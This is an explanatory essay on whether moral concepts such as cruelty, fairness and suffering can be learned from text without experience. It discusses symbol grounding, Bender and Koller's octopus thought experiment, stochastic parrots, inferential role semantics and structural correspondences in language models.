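# Whether moral concepts can be learned from text without experience of harm and welfare

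## What learning a moral concept from words would mean

Moral concepts, such as cruelty, fairness, betrayal and wrongness, are the ones people use to judge what they do to one another. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether a learner could acquire them from language alone, if it had never experienced pain, loss or unfair treatment. The experience requirement is the claim that a learner cannot grasp a moral concept without having felt or lived through something relevant.

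A five-year-old girl might learn the word "cruel" when her older cousin twists her arm and laughs at her crying, and her mother tells her that this was cruel. When she later hears the word used for a stepmother in a fairy tale and for a boy who pulls the legs off a spider, she can connect it to her sore arm and her cousin's laugh. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, picks up the word by being trained to predict text, including a vast number of sentences that contain "cruel". Nothing in that training corresponds to the sore arm. Yet if someone asks whether it is cruel to laugh at a crying child, the model and the grown girl will probably give much the same answer, and the model may well give the longer explanation. The dispute is over whether she has something the model lacks and, if she does, whether it is part of the concept or only part of how she learned it.

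### The Chinese dictionary

The worry about the model is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. He called this a merry-go-round, because each definition leads the learner to more Chinese characters and never to anything the learner understands.

Harnad gave the example in two versions. In the first, the learner already speaks another language. Learning Chinese is then very hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, using a first language and what they know of the world. In the second, the learner must learn Chinese as a first language. Harnad thought this version was impossible and more like the situation of a computer that only manipulates symbols.

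A symbol is grounded when something other than more symbols connects it to what it is about. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system could acquire such connections of its own, unlike a book, whose words have meaning only because readers supply it.

How many words would need this treatment? Fewer than one might expect. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, treated dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines, and looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could work out all the rest. Definitions run in circles, and a learner who knows no word in a circle has no way into it, so the set must contain at least one word from every circle. The smallest sets came to about 1 per cent of the dictionary. (Each dictionary has a huge number of such sets, so no particular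 list of words is the foundation.)

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues use an example close to morality, the German word *Schadenfreude*, which English speakers can learn from the phrase "glee at another's misfortune". "Misfortune" can perhaps be learned from a definition too, but they argue that "glee" has to get its meaning from direct experience. More generally, they argue that definitions can't teach words for new sensations, because a person must have a sensation to know what the word for it refers to. If the same is true of "suffering", a person must have suffered to learn that word and every word whose definition depends on it.

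Their account of how to teach "glee" complicates this, though. The teacher points to people who look and act gleeful, and have reason to, and then to people who do not. The lesson does not obviously depend on the pupil having felt glee, and a pupil who never had might still learn to sort the faces. So someone who argues for grounding may mean that a learner needs contact with the outward signs of a feeling, such as a face or a cry, or that it needs to have had the feeling. A camera would help with the outward signs, but showing that a learner needs a camera does not show that it needs to have been hurt. Only the need for the feeling itself is an experience requirement in the sense that matters for suffering.

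### How a model learns from text

A language model is a large network of numerical weights, which are adjusted during training. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context and the others less. The model starts out no better than chance, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes, and improves by repeating this process on an enormous scale. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who published every stage of their model's development, report in *Olmo 3* that the first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This broad initial training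 produces a base model. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, often on human feedback, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. A text-only model is trained without images, sound or a body. By the end, its vector for "cruel" should lie close to its vectors for "heartless" and "brutal", because those words appear in similar contexts.

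A dictionary defines words only by other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that language models raise the same difficulty in a new form, with numbers related only to other numbers. They note one difference, which is that a model's vectors reflect how people use a word, whereas the word's written shape is arbitrary. A large body of text also contains much more than definitions, including confessions, quarrels, and detailed accounts of being hurt.

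In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) denies that the extra material helps with grounding. He says people can learn most of their words from other words only because they learned some directly, by dealing with the things those words name. A model has no directly grounded words from which to learn the rest, so the meaning of its output comes from the people who wrote the training text, just as the meaning in a dictionary comes from its compilers. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models circumvent the grounding problem because humans had already put the meaning into the text.

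Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. They think what matters is reference, the connection between a representation and things in the world. Linking the word "horse" to a mental picture of a horse only connects one representation to another, and doesn't explain what connects the picture to horses. They think that some models, particularly those trained further on human feedback, may have the right sort of causal history to refer to things even without senses. They do not claim that such models understand anything.

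The point about pictures seems right for "horse" but is harder to apply to "pain". A picture of a horse only represents a horse, whereas the ache in the girl's arm is itself a pain, though some philosophers would add that it also represents damage to the arm. If experience ever connects a word directly to the thing it refers to, it should do so with words for feelings.

### Four kinds of moral word

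However, many moral words do not name feelings, and experience could be necessary for learning some moral words but not others.

"Suffering", "grief" and "humiliation" name states that people undergo, so they make the best case for requiring experience, but text still conveys a good deal about them. Someone who has only read about grief can know that it follows a loss, that it comes back on anniversaries, and that a widower may go on laying the table for two. They might lack only the knowledge of how grief feels.

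"Cruel" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. A rough definition would be "willing to cause suffering, or indifferent to it", so learning the word requires whatever learning "suffering" requires. But the definition does not settle how to apply the word. A dentist can cause pain without being cruel, and a father who refuses to speak to his son for a week may be cruel even though he never touches him. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could apply the word correctly to cases like these without seeing what is bad about cruelty. If nobody could, the learner must understand the evaluation as well as the facts, but that leaves open whether understanding the evaluation requires experience.

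Experiencing physical pain does little to help someone learn social concepts such as "fair" and "betray". The relevant experience, if there is any, would be of sharing things out, or of relying on someone and being let down. Text is full of rules and disputes about these matters, so a learner from text seems better placed to learn these concepts than to learn "grief".

Such words may not be independent of experience. When researchers ask people what comes to mind for abstract nouns, they list emotions, bodily experiences and social situations as well as associated words. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes this human pattern as highly consistent and cites theories on which these associations are part of what the words mean. Still, what comes to mind with a word may not be what a person needs in order to understand it. In *Humans, LLMs,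 and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott draws this distinction for the idea that people understand language by simulating what it describes. The weak version of the idea is that simulation happens during comprehension, perhaps as a by-product, while the strong version is that comprehension depends on it. Trott finds good evidence for the weak version. For instance, people are quicker to confirm that a sentence mentioned a nail when a picture shows the nail at the angle the sentence implied. The evidence for the strong version is patchier, and most of the research concerns concrete things like hammers and nails rather than abstract ones like justice, so it gives little reason to think that understanding "fair" does or doesn't depend on simulation.

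Finally, there are thin concepts such as "wrong" and "ought", which people use mainly to evaluate. Two people can mean the same thing by "wrong" and disagree about nearly every case. Wrongness has no sensation of its own, as toothache does, so if learning "wrong" requires experience, it would have to be experience of guilt or indignation, or, indirectly, of the felt states that make many acts wrong.

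### Five things experience might be needed for

Even for the single word "suffering", the experience requirement is several claims. Suppose a learner has never suffered. It might for that reason be unable to:

1. refer to suffering, so that its word is not about suffering at all;
2. possess the concept, meaning that it cannot think any thought with it, not even that wars cause suffering;
3. master the concept, meaning that it cannot apply and explain it well without relying on others;
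4. know that suffering is bad;
5. care about suffering.

Reference looks like the easiest of these to have without experience. People can refer to Paris without having been there, partly because of deference, which is using a word with its public meaning by relying on speakers who understand it better. Deference also shows how someone can possess a concept without mastering it. Suppose a man hears that a neighbour has gone to prison for embezzlement, and thinks that embezzlement is any theft from an office. He is wrong, but his belief is still about embezzlement, and he would accept a lawyer's correction. It is less clear whether a model could defer in this way. Its words all come from other speakers, but deferring seems to involve treating them as authorities on something, and predicting what they write may not amount to that.

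Tests can assess mastery most directly, since it shows in how a learner handles new cases and explains its answers. Anyone who has mastered a concept possesses it, so one learner who mastered "suffering" without ever having suffered would show that neither mastery nor possession requires that experience. A learner who failed the tests might still possess the concept, because the man with the wrong idea of embezzlement would also fail such tests, even though he possesses the concept of embezzlement.

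Some people will not accept good answers as proof of mastery. Harnad holds that it feels like something to understand a sentence, and that a model's verbal ability comes without this feeling. If understanding is partly a feeling, no set of answers could prove that a model understands suffering, or even arithmetic. But this doubt applies to machine understanding in general, so it gives no special reason to think that moral words are harder to learn than others.

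The remaining claims concern more than mastery of the concept. A learner could presumably learn from testimony that suffering is bad, as people learn that arsenic is poisonous. The opposing view is that someone in pain is acquainted with its badness, and that no report can convey this acquaintance. Caring about suffering is different again, since people can understand suffering without caring about it, and care without understanding. A skilled torturer understands suffering better than most people do and uses that understanding to cause it. A toddler who pats her crying brother cares about something she could not explain. So even if nobody could care about suffering without having suffered, someone might still master the concept without that experience.

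### Whether morality comes down to harm

If a learner from text had a poor grasp only of suffering, how much this mattered would depend partly on how central harm is to morality, and moral psychologists disagree about that. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main positions. According to Schein and Gray's theory of dyadic morality, moral judgements of all kinds largely reduce to perceived harm of one party by another. On this theory, a person who condemns the desecration of a grave sees a victim, perhaps the family or even the dead. Moral foundations theory instead treats care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as distinct concerns, and a recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The evidence falls somewhere between the two, since studies often find several dimensions, but these correlate with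 one another.

If the harm-based theory is right, a learner's weak grasp of "suffering" could weaken its grasp of the whole moral vocabulary. If the pluralists are right, the weakness might affect only some concepts, and a learner that was unreliable about cruelty could still be reliable about what a soldier owes to his unit. But pluralism might also require several kinds of experience where the harm-based theory suggests one, since understanding loyalty might require having belonged to something, and understanding sanctity might require having felt disgust.

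The harm-based theory also does not imply that the learner must have been hurt. It concerns perceived harm, and people who have never broken a leg can easily see that a broken leg is harmful. Harm also includes more than suffering, since a thief harms an owner who never notices the loss. Both theories describe how human beings reach moral judgements, so a learner might reach the same judgements another way. But a faulty idea of suffering matters more under the harm-based theory. A learner with such an idea might still judge a broken promise well on the pluralist view, but on the harm-based view its judgement of the promise is suspect too, because seeing why breaking it is wrong means seeing whom it hurts.

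## The octopus that overhears talk of cruelty

Harnad is not the only one to doubt that more text would help. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no learner can get from the form of language to its meaning, however much text it sees, and they illustrated this with a story about an octopus. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.)

Two English speakers, A and B, wash up on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs connected by an underwater cable, and A and B begin typing messages to each other. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit or see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict how B will answer anything A types. It also notices that certain words occur in similar contexts, and perhaps guesses that it can often swap one for another.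 Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable, and starts answering A, pretending to be B.

Bender and Koller think the octopus could manage small talk, which mostly serves a social purpose and only has to be coherent. But one day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building it, and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied with this. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to turn them into a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to tell her. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail the test here, if A survived long enough to notice.

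The octopus in "Climbing towards NLU" stands for a language model, which the paper defines narrowly as a system trained only to predict strings of text. A model that also learned from captioned photographs would fall outside the argument. So would one trained on pairs of sentences that people had labeled for whether the first implies the second. Today's chatbots may fall outside it too, because they are further trained on human feedback.

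### The argument behind the story

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a signer's hands. They define meaning as a relation between forms and what people use them to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use e to convey i, which might be to pass on information, to get someone to do something, or just to be sociable. One expression can belong to many pairs. A speaker can use "That was cruel" to condemn a man for beating his horse or to congratulate a friend on a good joke at the speaker's expense. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from it. A listener does this by combining the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next, with what she knows about the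 situation and the speaker.

Intents have to concern something outside language, though it may be as abstract as a bank account. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A learner that receives only form observes expressions, but never the intents behind them or the things those intents concern.
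3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.
4. So a learner that receives only form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also conclude that the learner will eventually say something that a speaker who understood would not say, because people's lives keep changing and so they keep forming new intents.

### Three messages about harm

A and B never discuss right and wrong in the original story, so the three messages that follow are invented to test the argument when A and B do.

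In the first, A remembers a man in her village who used to kick his dog for fun, and asks whether B agrees that he was cruel. The octopus replies, "Of course he was. Poor dog." A and B have condemned many people over the cable, and they always responded this way to hurting animals for fun, so the question is as routine as small talk. The octopus has had no contact with the things the words refer to. It has never seen a dog and could not tell a kick from a pat. It may also never have felt anything like a kick. But neither lack affects its answer, so a test of routine verdicts would not detect either.

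In the second message, A says she brushed against an unfamiliar plant an hour ago and her hand is still burning. She plans to give the captain of the rescue boat a bouquet of it and asks, "Wouldn't that be funny?" B would probably tell her not to, because people put their faces into bouquets, and whatever burned her hand would get into the captain's eyes. No earlier message describes this plant. The octopus may well answer, "Ha, great idea!" if A and B have only mentioned bouquets in connection with weddings.

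That would be a moral mistake, but the octopus would make it because it knows too little about flowers and faces. B can avoid the mistake without ever having touched a stinging plant. Having felt pain might help B judge how serious the prank is, since it would be a joke if it caused a mild itch but an assault if it caused an hour of agony. But A could convey much of this by saying that she can't close her hand, or that she cried. The octopus story gives no reason to think that such descriptions always leave out something that matters to the verdict, though perhaps they do.

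In the third message, A writes that her brother drowned a year ago today and that she can't sleep, and she asks B to say something. The octopus sends what B used to send on bad nights: "I'm so sorry. I'm here." On Bender and Koller's account, this should go well because the message has a mainly social function. Yet the octopus seems most fraudulent here, and only partly because it is lying about who is there. It has never mourned anyone or been comforted, and photographs of the island would not make up for that.

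But B may never have lost anyone either. In that case B might comfort A clumsily, but would still understand what she had written. So if the octopus doesn't understand, it can't be simply because it has never been bereaved. A also wants someone to care that she is unhappy, but caring about suffering is different from mastering the concept.

### The missing premise about experience

A detail of the original story helps here. The octopus cuts the cable because it is lonely, so it has felt at least one of the things that people on islands write about. Nothing in the story rules out that a shark once bit it, either. Even so, when A types "I'm lonely", the octopus has no obvious way to tell that the word is about the feeling it has itself, because it has never encountered the word together with anything except other words. The argument would go through unchanged for an octopus that had felt everything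 A has ever felt. It therefore can't show that the octopus fails for want of feeling. (A language model, on the usual assumptions, lacks the feelings as well, but the argument makes no use of that.)

Someone who wants to conclude that moral concepts require experience would have to add a premise, perhaps that some of the intents behind moral words concern how things feel, and that only those who have had the feeling can recover those intents.

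Bender and Koller allow for the first half. They say that people talk about their inner as well as their outer worlds, and when A writes that her hand is burning, she may partly want to convey how it feels. They don't argue for the second half, and nothing they propose adding to a learner's training involves hurting it. They suggest photographs, and records of conversations that show whether the speakers understood each other, through signs such as eye gaze and emotional stress. They also cite a study in which toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a label from an adult who was attending to the same thing as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. If that is a guide to learning in general, a learner needs someone who attends to the same things it does, but the study doesn't show whether it also needs to have suffered.

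In more recent lecture slides, Bender (2026) comes closer to the missing premise when she objects to a comparison between language models and Deafblind people. A defender of the models had used the comparison to argue that no particular sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender replies that he can't show that models are like people, "with internal lives, relationships, and full personhood". This is a good reason to find the comparison insulting, but it would be a new claim about what understanding requires, because the octopus did have an internal life and, according to the 2020 argument, still didn't understand what it overheard.

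### Predictions that failed

Bender and Koller tested their story on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave it a prompt in which a man chased by a bear asks a survival expert what to do with some sticks, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the expert recommends punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. In another, he says to place the sticks over your head, after which your heart will stop and you will feel no fear. They also asked the model to continue "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number at all. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

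This proved wrong within months. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave similar prompts to GPT-3, the next model in the series. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some extra prompting, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. It was also a pure language model in the relevant sense, so nothing extra in its training explains its success.

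Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, suggests that the prediction failed because Bender and Koller made too little allowance for a learner that builds a model of whatever its data describe. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could not visit or move a planet. They watched lights move across the sky, tried out theories to explain the movement, and had reason to prefer the simpler ones. Similarly, the simplest explanation of many correct sums is addition. The comparison seems fair, although the astronomers could see the lights they were theorising about, and the octopus has only messages.

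Michael argues that the original experiments were a poor test even of GPT-2. The model had learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins "Three plus five equals" may well be a story in which somebody gets the sum wrong. People also tend to leave out the obvious, so "pigs fly" may turn up in text more often than "pigs walk". A model could therefore have learned a fact and still rarely produce it. The same problem could arise with morality. Few people bother to write down that kicking a dog hurts it, so a model that failed to produce that statement might still have the concept of harm.

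The octopus failed on the stinging bouquet because it had not learned enough about bouquets from two people's messages. A model trained on much of the internet has presumably read about nettles, practical jokes, and people sniffing flowers, and it could combine what it read. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because the octopus may listen for as long as it likes, and that to stay convincing it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a child who has learned to carry digits can do new sums without having memorised them, and a learner that has worked out how pranks hurt people might similarly be able to judge a new prank.

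### If nothing gives the octopus away

Suppose A never notices anything wrong with the octopus's replies. It tells her to leave the plant alone, gives sensible advice about bears, and says the right thing about her brother. One possible response is that it now understands her. On a behavioural view, understanding language is just being reliably disposed to use it in the right way, however that disposition was acquired. Michael asks why, if the test consists entirely of producing text, the octopus couldn't in principle learn the exact pattern of B's answers. On this view, Bender and Koller have at most described a learner with too little information, and have not shown that every learner from text must be in the same position.

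Their main defence is that people are far too ready to find meaning in words. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a simple conversational program, even though they knew what it was. When the octopus sent "Cool idea, great job!", A supplied all the meaning herself, and she would read even more into "I'm so sorry. I'm here." This is a good reason to distrust a few moving exchanges, but a weaker reason to distrust a long run of correct verdicts on new cases, where A's generous interpretation can't supply the right answer.

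Judges can also err in the other direction, so failing the test does not prove a lack of understanding. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, point out that a person might fail it. A human B who knew nothing about bears could be as useless as the octopus, and A might then wrongly conclude that B didn't understand English.

Bender and Koller gave different answers when pressed on such points in an online discussion of their paper, which Michael quotes. Koller held that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form. This is a claim about behaviour, but it sets no deadline, so no success by the learner can refute it. Bender said the point was what the octopus's input lacked, not really whether it could fool A. No result could refute her version either, so it doesn't help predict whether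 a model will recognise cruelty when someone describes it.

Bowman (2021) makes a similar point in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, where he complains about how other researchers cite the paper. He accepts the paper's core claim on some common definitions of meaning. If meaning relates language to something outside it, then a system that encounters the world only through language can't access meaning. But he denies that this alone predicts anything about tasks carried out entirely in language. On this definition, a translation program that built a rich internal model of the world from text and used it for every sentence would still be working without meaning.

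Bowman found other papers treating the argument as an experimental result. Utama and colleagues cited it as having found that successful models merely exploit biased patterns in their data. Jang and Lukasiewicz used it to motivate a new training technique, but the model still learned from form alone, so the technique could not have helped if the argument was right. Bender and Koller are arguably not to blame for such citations, but their claim that a system that learns only from form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" makes the misreading easier to understand.

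Anyone who cites the octopus to show that a chatbot will misjudge cruel acts needs evidence about chatbots. The octopus better supports the claim that a chatbot's correct judgements are not really about cruelty, but anyone making that claim has to defend the definition of meaning behind it.

### Parrots

In a 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a related comparison, more famous than the octopus, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the charge as being that models glue linguistic forms together according to probabilistic patterns, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper was about other concerns, which Bender (2025) lists as including environmental and financial costs, poorly documented training data full of hegemonic viewpoints, and machine-made text that misleads people.

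The parrot metaphor adds little to the octopus on the question of meaning except a suggestion of repetition, and that suggestion is the metaphor's weakest part. The octopus is brilliant and fails only because it is cut off from the islands, whereas a parrot repeats what it has heard. A good answer about the bouquet would therefore be evidence against the parrot but not against Bender's version of the octopus. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the parrot phrase was coined for models that only predict the next token, and that today's systems are nothing like them.

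Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, defends the phrase on narrower grounds. She says it was meant to name the mistake of inferring that models are intelligent from their fluent language, which people make because they associate fluency with intelligence. She is right that this is a mistake, and so is inferring from a moving paragraph about grief that its source knows what grief is. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so rejecting this one doesn't show that models lack the concept of grief.

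### Whether the definition assumes the conclusion

Downes, a writer on learning and technology, thinks the octopus and parrot arguments both beg the question. Sugawara and Tsugita likewise read Bender and Koller as holding that systems restricted to form fail to understand "by definition". If meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, and the octopus has only language, its failure to understand seems to follow without further argument.

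In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) make a related objection to critics who describe models as "semantic zombies", which behave exactly like speakers who understand but whose words refer to nothing. Philosophers have long imagined zombies that behave like people but feel nothing, and that idea is at least coherent if feelings don't cause behaviour. But the usual reason for believing in mental representations is that they explain behaviour, so critics who assume that all the behaviour could occur without them are assuming the point in dispute.

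Bender and Koller answer that they made their definition as general as they could. It requires only that meaning connect language to something outside language, and they think a definition without this requirement would ignore the purpose of language, which is to convey intents to other people. This seems reasonable, since the definition specifies what the octopus would have to learn but leaves open whether it could learn this from the messages. Premise 3 is the claim that it could not, and Bender and Koller support that claim mainly with examples, some of which have not held up.

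Someone can reject premise 3 and keep the definition. Gomes and Shyam argue that people gain most of their knowledge from earlier knowledge rather than from direct contact with its objects, and that centuries of writing have stored much of it in text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus thought experiment is most convincing to those who already think that a representation can be about something only through causal or informational links to the world. Other proposals rely on the structure of the vocabulary or deference to the original speakers.

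Premise 3 may also be more plausible for some words than for others. A and B have little reason to describe coconuts to each other, because both can see one. When people call something cruel, they often go on to say who was hurt, whether the person responsible meant it, and what that person should have done instead, because the listener was not there or disagrees. The octopus would therefore overhear much more about why people call something cruel than about why they call something a coconut, even if it could not recognise a cruel act by sight.

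## A learner who has only the relations between moral words

By overhearing A and B, the octopus would learn how "cruel" connects with other words, for instance that "he didn't mean to" counts as a defence. According to some theories, such connections make up most of the word's meaning. These theories hold that a word gets its meaning from its inferential role, the pattern of inferences that lead to it and follow from it, rather than from a link to something in the world.

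Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use a theory of this kind to answer Bender and Koller. Their best example is "postage stamp". Everyone can picture a typical stamp, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass or track them entirely online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the things it refers to can't determine the concept. Very roughly, a stamp is whatever you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. The concept therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and changes when they do. For example, once credit cards existed, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

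Words like "justice" have no obvious referent, yet people understand them. Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach the roles of such words because human concepts produced the text, so a learner can infer the concepts from it, much as a theorist can infer gravity from the moon's movements. To find out whether a particular model has learned such a role, researchers would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, since they can't tell from its training data.

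They think a concept's role can include more than its relations to other words. They treat reference, colour and valence as optional parts of that role, which matter for some concepts and not others. They also allow that a machine might need to act and perceive much as people do to reach the richest understanding. So someone who accepts their theory can still think that a learner from text has only part of the role of "suffering", because how suffering feels is another part.

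### A child learning "fairness"

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) apply a similar idea to moral words in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (an LLM is a large language model). They ask how a child learns what "fairness" means. She picks up some of the norms of fairness her society already has. Slowly she comes to think of effort as fairly earning a reward, and to associate the word with other ideas, such as what people deserve. When she shouts "That's unfair!", she is invoking all these ideas as well as complaining about a broken rule. She then passes any misconceptions she has back into the world through what she says and does.

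For Pock and colleagues, the concept of fairness consists of these connections between words. A base model trained on a representative body of text would have them too, so it would already have grasped morality "in concept". They even think a body would be a hindrance, because bodily experience is particular to one creature while social concepts are shared. They admit that real training text is not representative, and that cultures which pass down their norms mainly by word of mouth may be overlooked.

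The example of fairness is more convincing than an example of suffering would be. On this theory, meaning consists of relations between experiences, which for a model are its tokens, and an experience has no content until it is related to others. That may be acceptable for "fairness", which nobody could learn from a single sensation. But a baby's first scald seems to have content before she connects it with anything else. The example also doesn't show what can be learned from the relations between words alone, because a real child has usually been given the smaller slice of cake at some point, as well as having heard people talk about fairness.

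### Two pairs of words

A small invented example shows what the connections leave out. Suppose that everything a learner knows about the words "harm", "help", "blame" and "praise" comes from four sentences:

1. People blame whoever harms them.
2. People praise whoever helps them.
3. Nobody praises a person for harming.
4. Nobody blames a person for helping.

Now swap "harm" with "help" and "blame" with "praise" throughout. The first two sentences turn into each other, and so do the last two, so the learner ends up with the same four sentences. Anything it can say about the place of "harm" in the pattern is equally true of the place of "help". It can tell that harm goes with blame and help with praise, but not which pair is the bad one. (This is hard to see for anyone who already knows English. It helps to replace the four words with nonsense.)

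Suppose the learner then reads two more sentences:

5. People flee from whoever harms them.
6. People cry when someone harms them.

The swap no longer works, because it would produce "People flee from whoever helps them", which the learner has never read. The learner can now tell the pairs apart, because "harm" goes with fleeing and crying. But it learns which pair is bad only if it already knows something about fleeing and crying, which are otherwise just two more words. If it also reads that people run towards whoever helps them and laugh when someone helps them, a larger swap that also exchanges "flee from" with "run towards" and "cry" with "laugh" leaves the same set of sentences.

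Real English is surely less tidy than this. People often cry at happy events such as weddings, but they rarely laugh because they are injured. Harm leads to ambulances, lawsuits and scars, and help has no matching set of consequences. It seems very unlikely that any swap of words would leave the whole of English unchanged, so a learner with enough text could probably find a set of relations that only "harm" has. The sentence "Harm is bad" would add one more relation to that set, and a defender of inferential roles may say that knowing enough of these relations is all that knowing harm is bad requires. The critic will reply that "bad" is also only a word to this learner.

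They might agree that the learner would need little help. If it knew what crying was, it could learn roughly what harm is from sentence 6, and then something about blame from sentence 1. Piantadosi and Hill cite a similar result for real models, which needed only a few examples tied to the world to align their own structure with the world's. As with "glee", this suggests that the learner needs grounding, but not yet that it needs experience of harm, because watching other people cry might be enough.

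### Newman's objection

Even a pattern that rules out every swap may leave open what it is a pattern of. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose we know that some relation R holds among the members of a collection in a certain pattern. Take any other collection of the same size, and use a rule f to pair each member of the first with exactly one member of the second. Then define a new relation R* as follows:

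R*(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds.

R* has the same structure as R, and it exists as long as there are enough things to pair off. So if we know only that some relation among certain things has this structure, we know little more than how many things there are. If everything we say in English about harm fits people hurting one another, then, given enough teaspoons, it also fits some strange relation among them.

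R* seems to be only a list of pairs chosen to make the pattern fit, not a real relation, and very few genuine relations besides harming are likely to fit everything said about harm in English. But a learner who rules out R* for this reason is relying on an assumption about which relations are genuine, and that assumption doesn't come from the pattern.

Williams discusses the modern version of this problem in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A structural correspondence matches a system's internal states to things outside it so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Researchers have found such correspondences in models trained on text. Words for similar colours, for instance, tend to produce similar internal activity, though the match with human colour space is modest. Others have looked for moral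 structure in the same way. But correspondences are easy to find, as Newman's argument suggests, so Williams thinks that a correspondence can make a state represent something only if the system exploits that correspondence.

This requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal relations, and that the correspondence help explain why the system succeeds at its task. If neurons differed slightly in hue, and their hues happened to mirror something outside the head, the hues would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Distances in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but they would not represent the asteroids, because the match would not help explain why the frog's behavior succeeds.

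A more serious rival explanation applies to text-only models. The way people use colour words mirrors the relations between colours, so a model might exploit only the pattern of usage and match the colours as a side effect. Williams gives an example of how predicting usage could differ from describing the world. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams argues that initial training sets only the prediction task, while human feedback can add the task of giving appropriate and true answers.

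In a moral version, suppose nearly all the training text treats boiling lobsters alive as harmless, but lobsters in fact suffer terribly. The answer "It isn't cruel" would then be false even though it predicts the text well. Human feedback would improve on that answer only if the people giving it knew more about lobsters than the people who wrote the text. So feedback gives a model a task besides prediction, but it may reward a moral mistake that everyone shares.

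Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model relies on how its internal activity matches the world or how it matches the statistics of text. Researchers would alter the activity to fit one or the other more closely, and see which change improved the model's performance more. Chen and colleagues did part of this for geography. They pushed two models' activity away from the values that matched a city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at identifying which country the city was in. But they didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the activity matched patterns of word use. The experiment would be even harder to run for cruelty, because people disagree about which acts are cruel, whereas researchers can look up a city's coordinates.

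### From judgement to intention

The roles described so far consist of connections between words, but most theories of inferential role include more. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, quotes Ned Block's definition of a role, which covers everything a mental state does in reasoning and in linking the senses to behaviour. Philosophers call the link from seeing a cat to thinking "cat" a language entry, and the link from a thought to an action a language exit. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories based on inference need some interaction of this kind with the world.

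Moral words seem to need exits more than most words do. Nothing about what to do follows from the thought that an act is frequent. But a woman who concludes that she ought to visit her father in hospital, and then makes no plan to go and sees no need for one, seems to have missed the point of the word. In Ralph Wedgwood's work, as Chrisman explains in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*, this is part of the meaning of "ought". Understanding a term requires being disposed to follow the basic rules of rationality for using it, and these include:

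- from believing that something ought to be so, all things considered, to planning for it to be so;
- from believing that one course of action is better for me than another, all things considered, to preferring it.

In both cases the step leads from a belief to something that is not a belief. It can't be an inference from one sentence to another, because a plan is not a sentence. Text contains many reports of the step, such as "I realised I ought to go, so I got my coat", and a model can learn to continue the first half with the second. But writing "so I will go" is not the same as intending to go. Piantadosi and Hill think models probably do plan in some implicit sense when they produce language. Even if they do, a model can plan how to end a sentence without planning to do what the sentence recommends.

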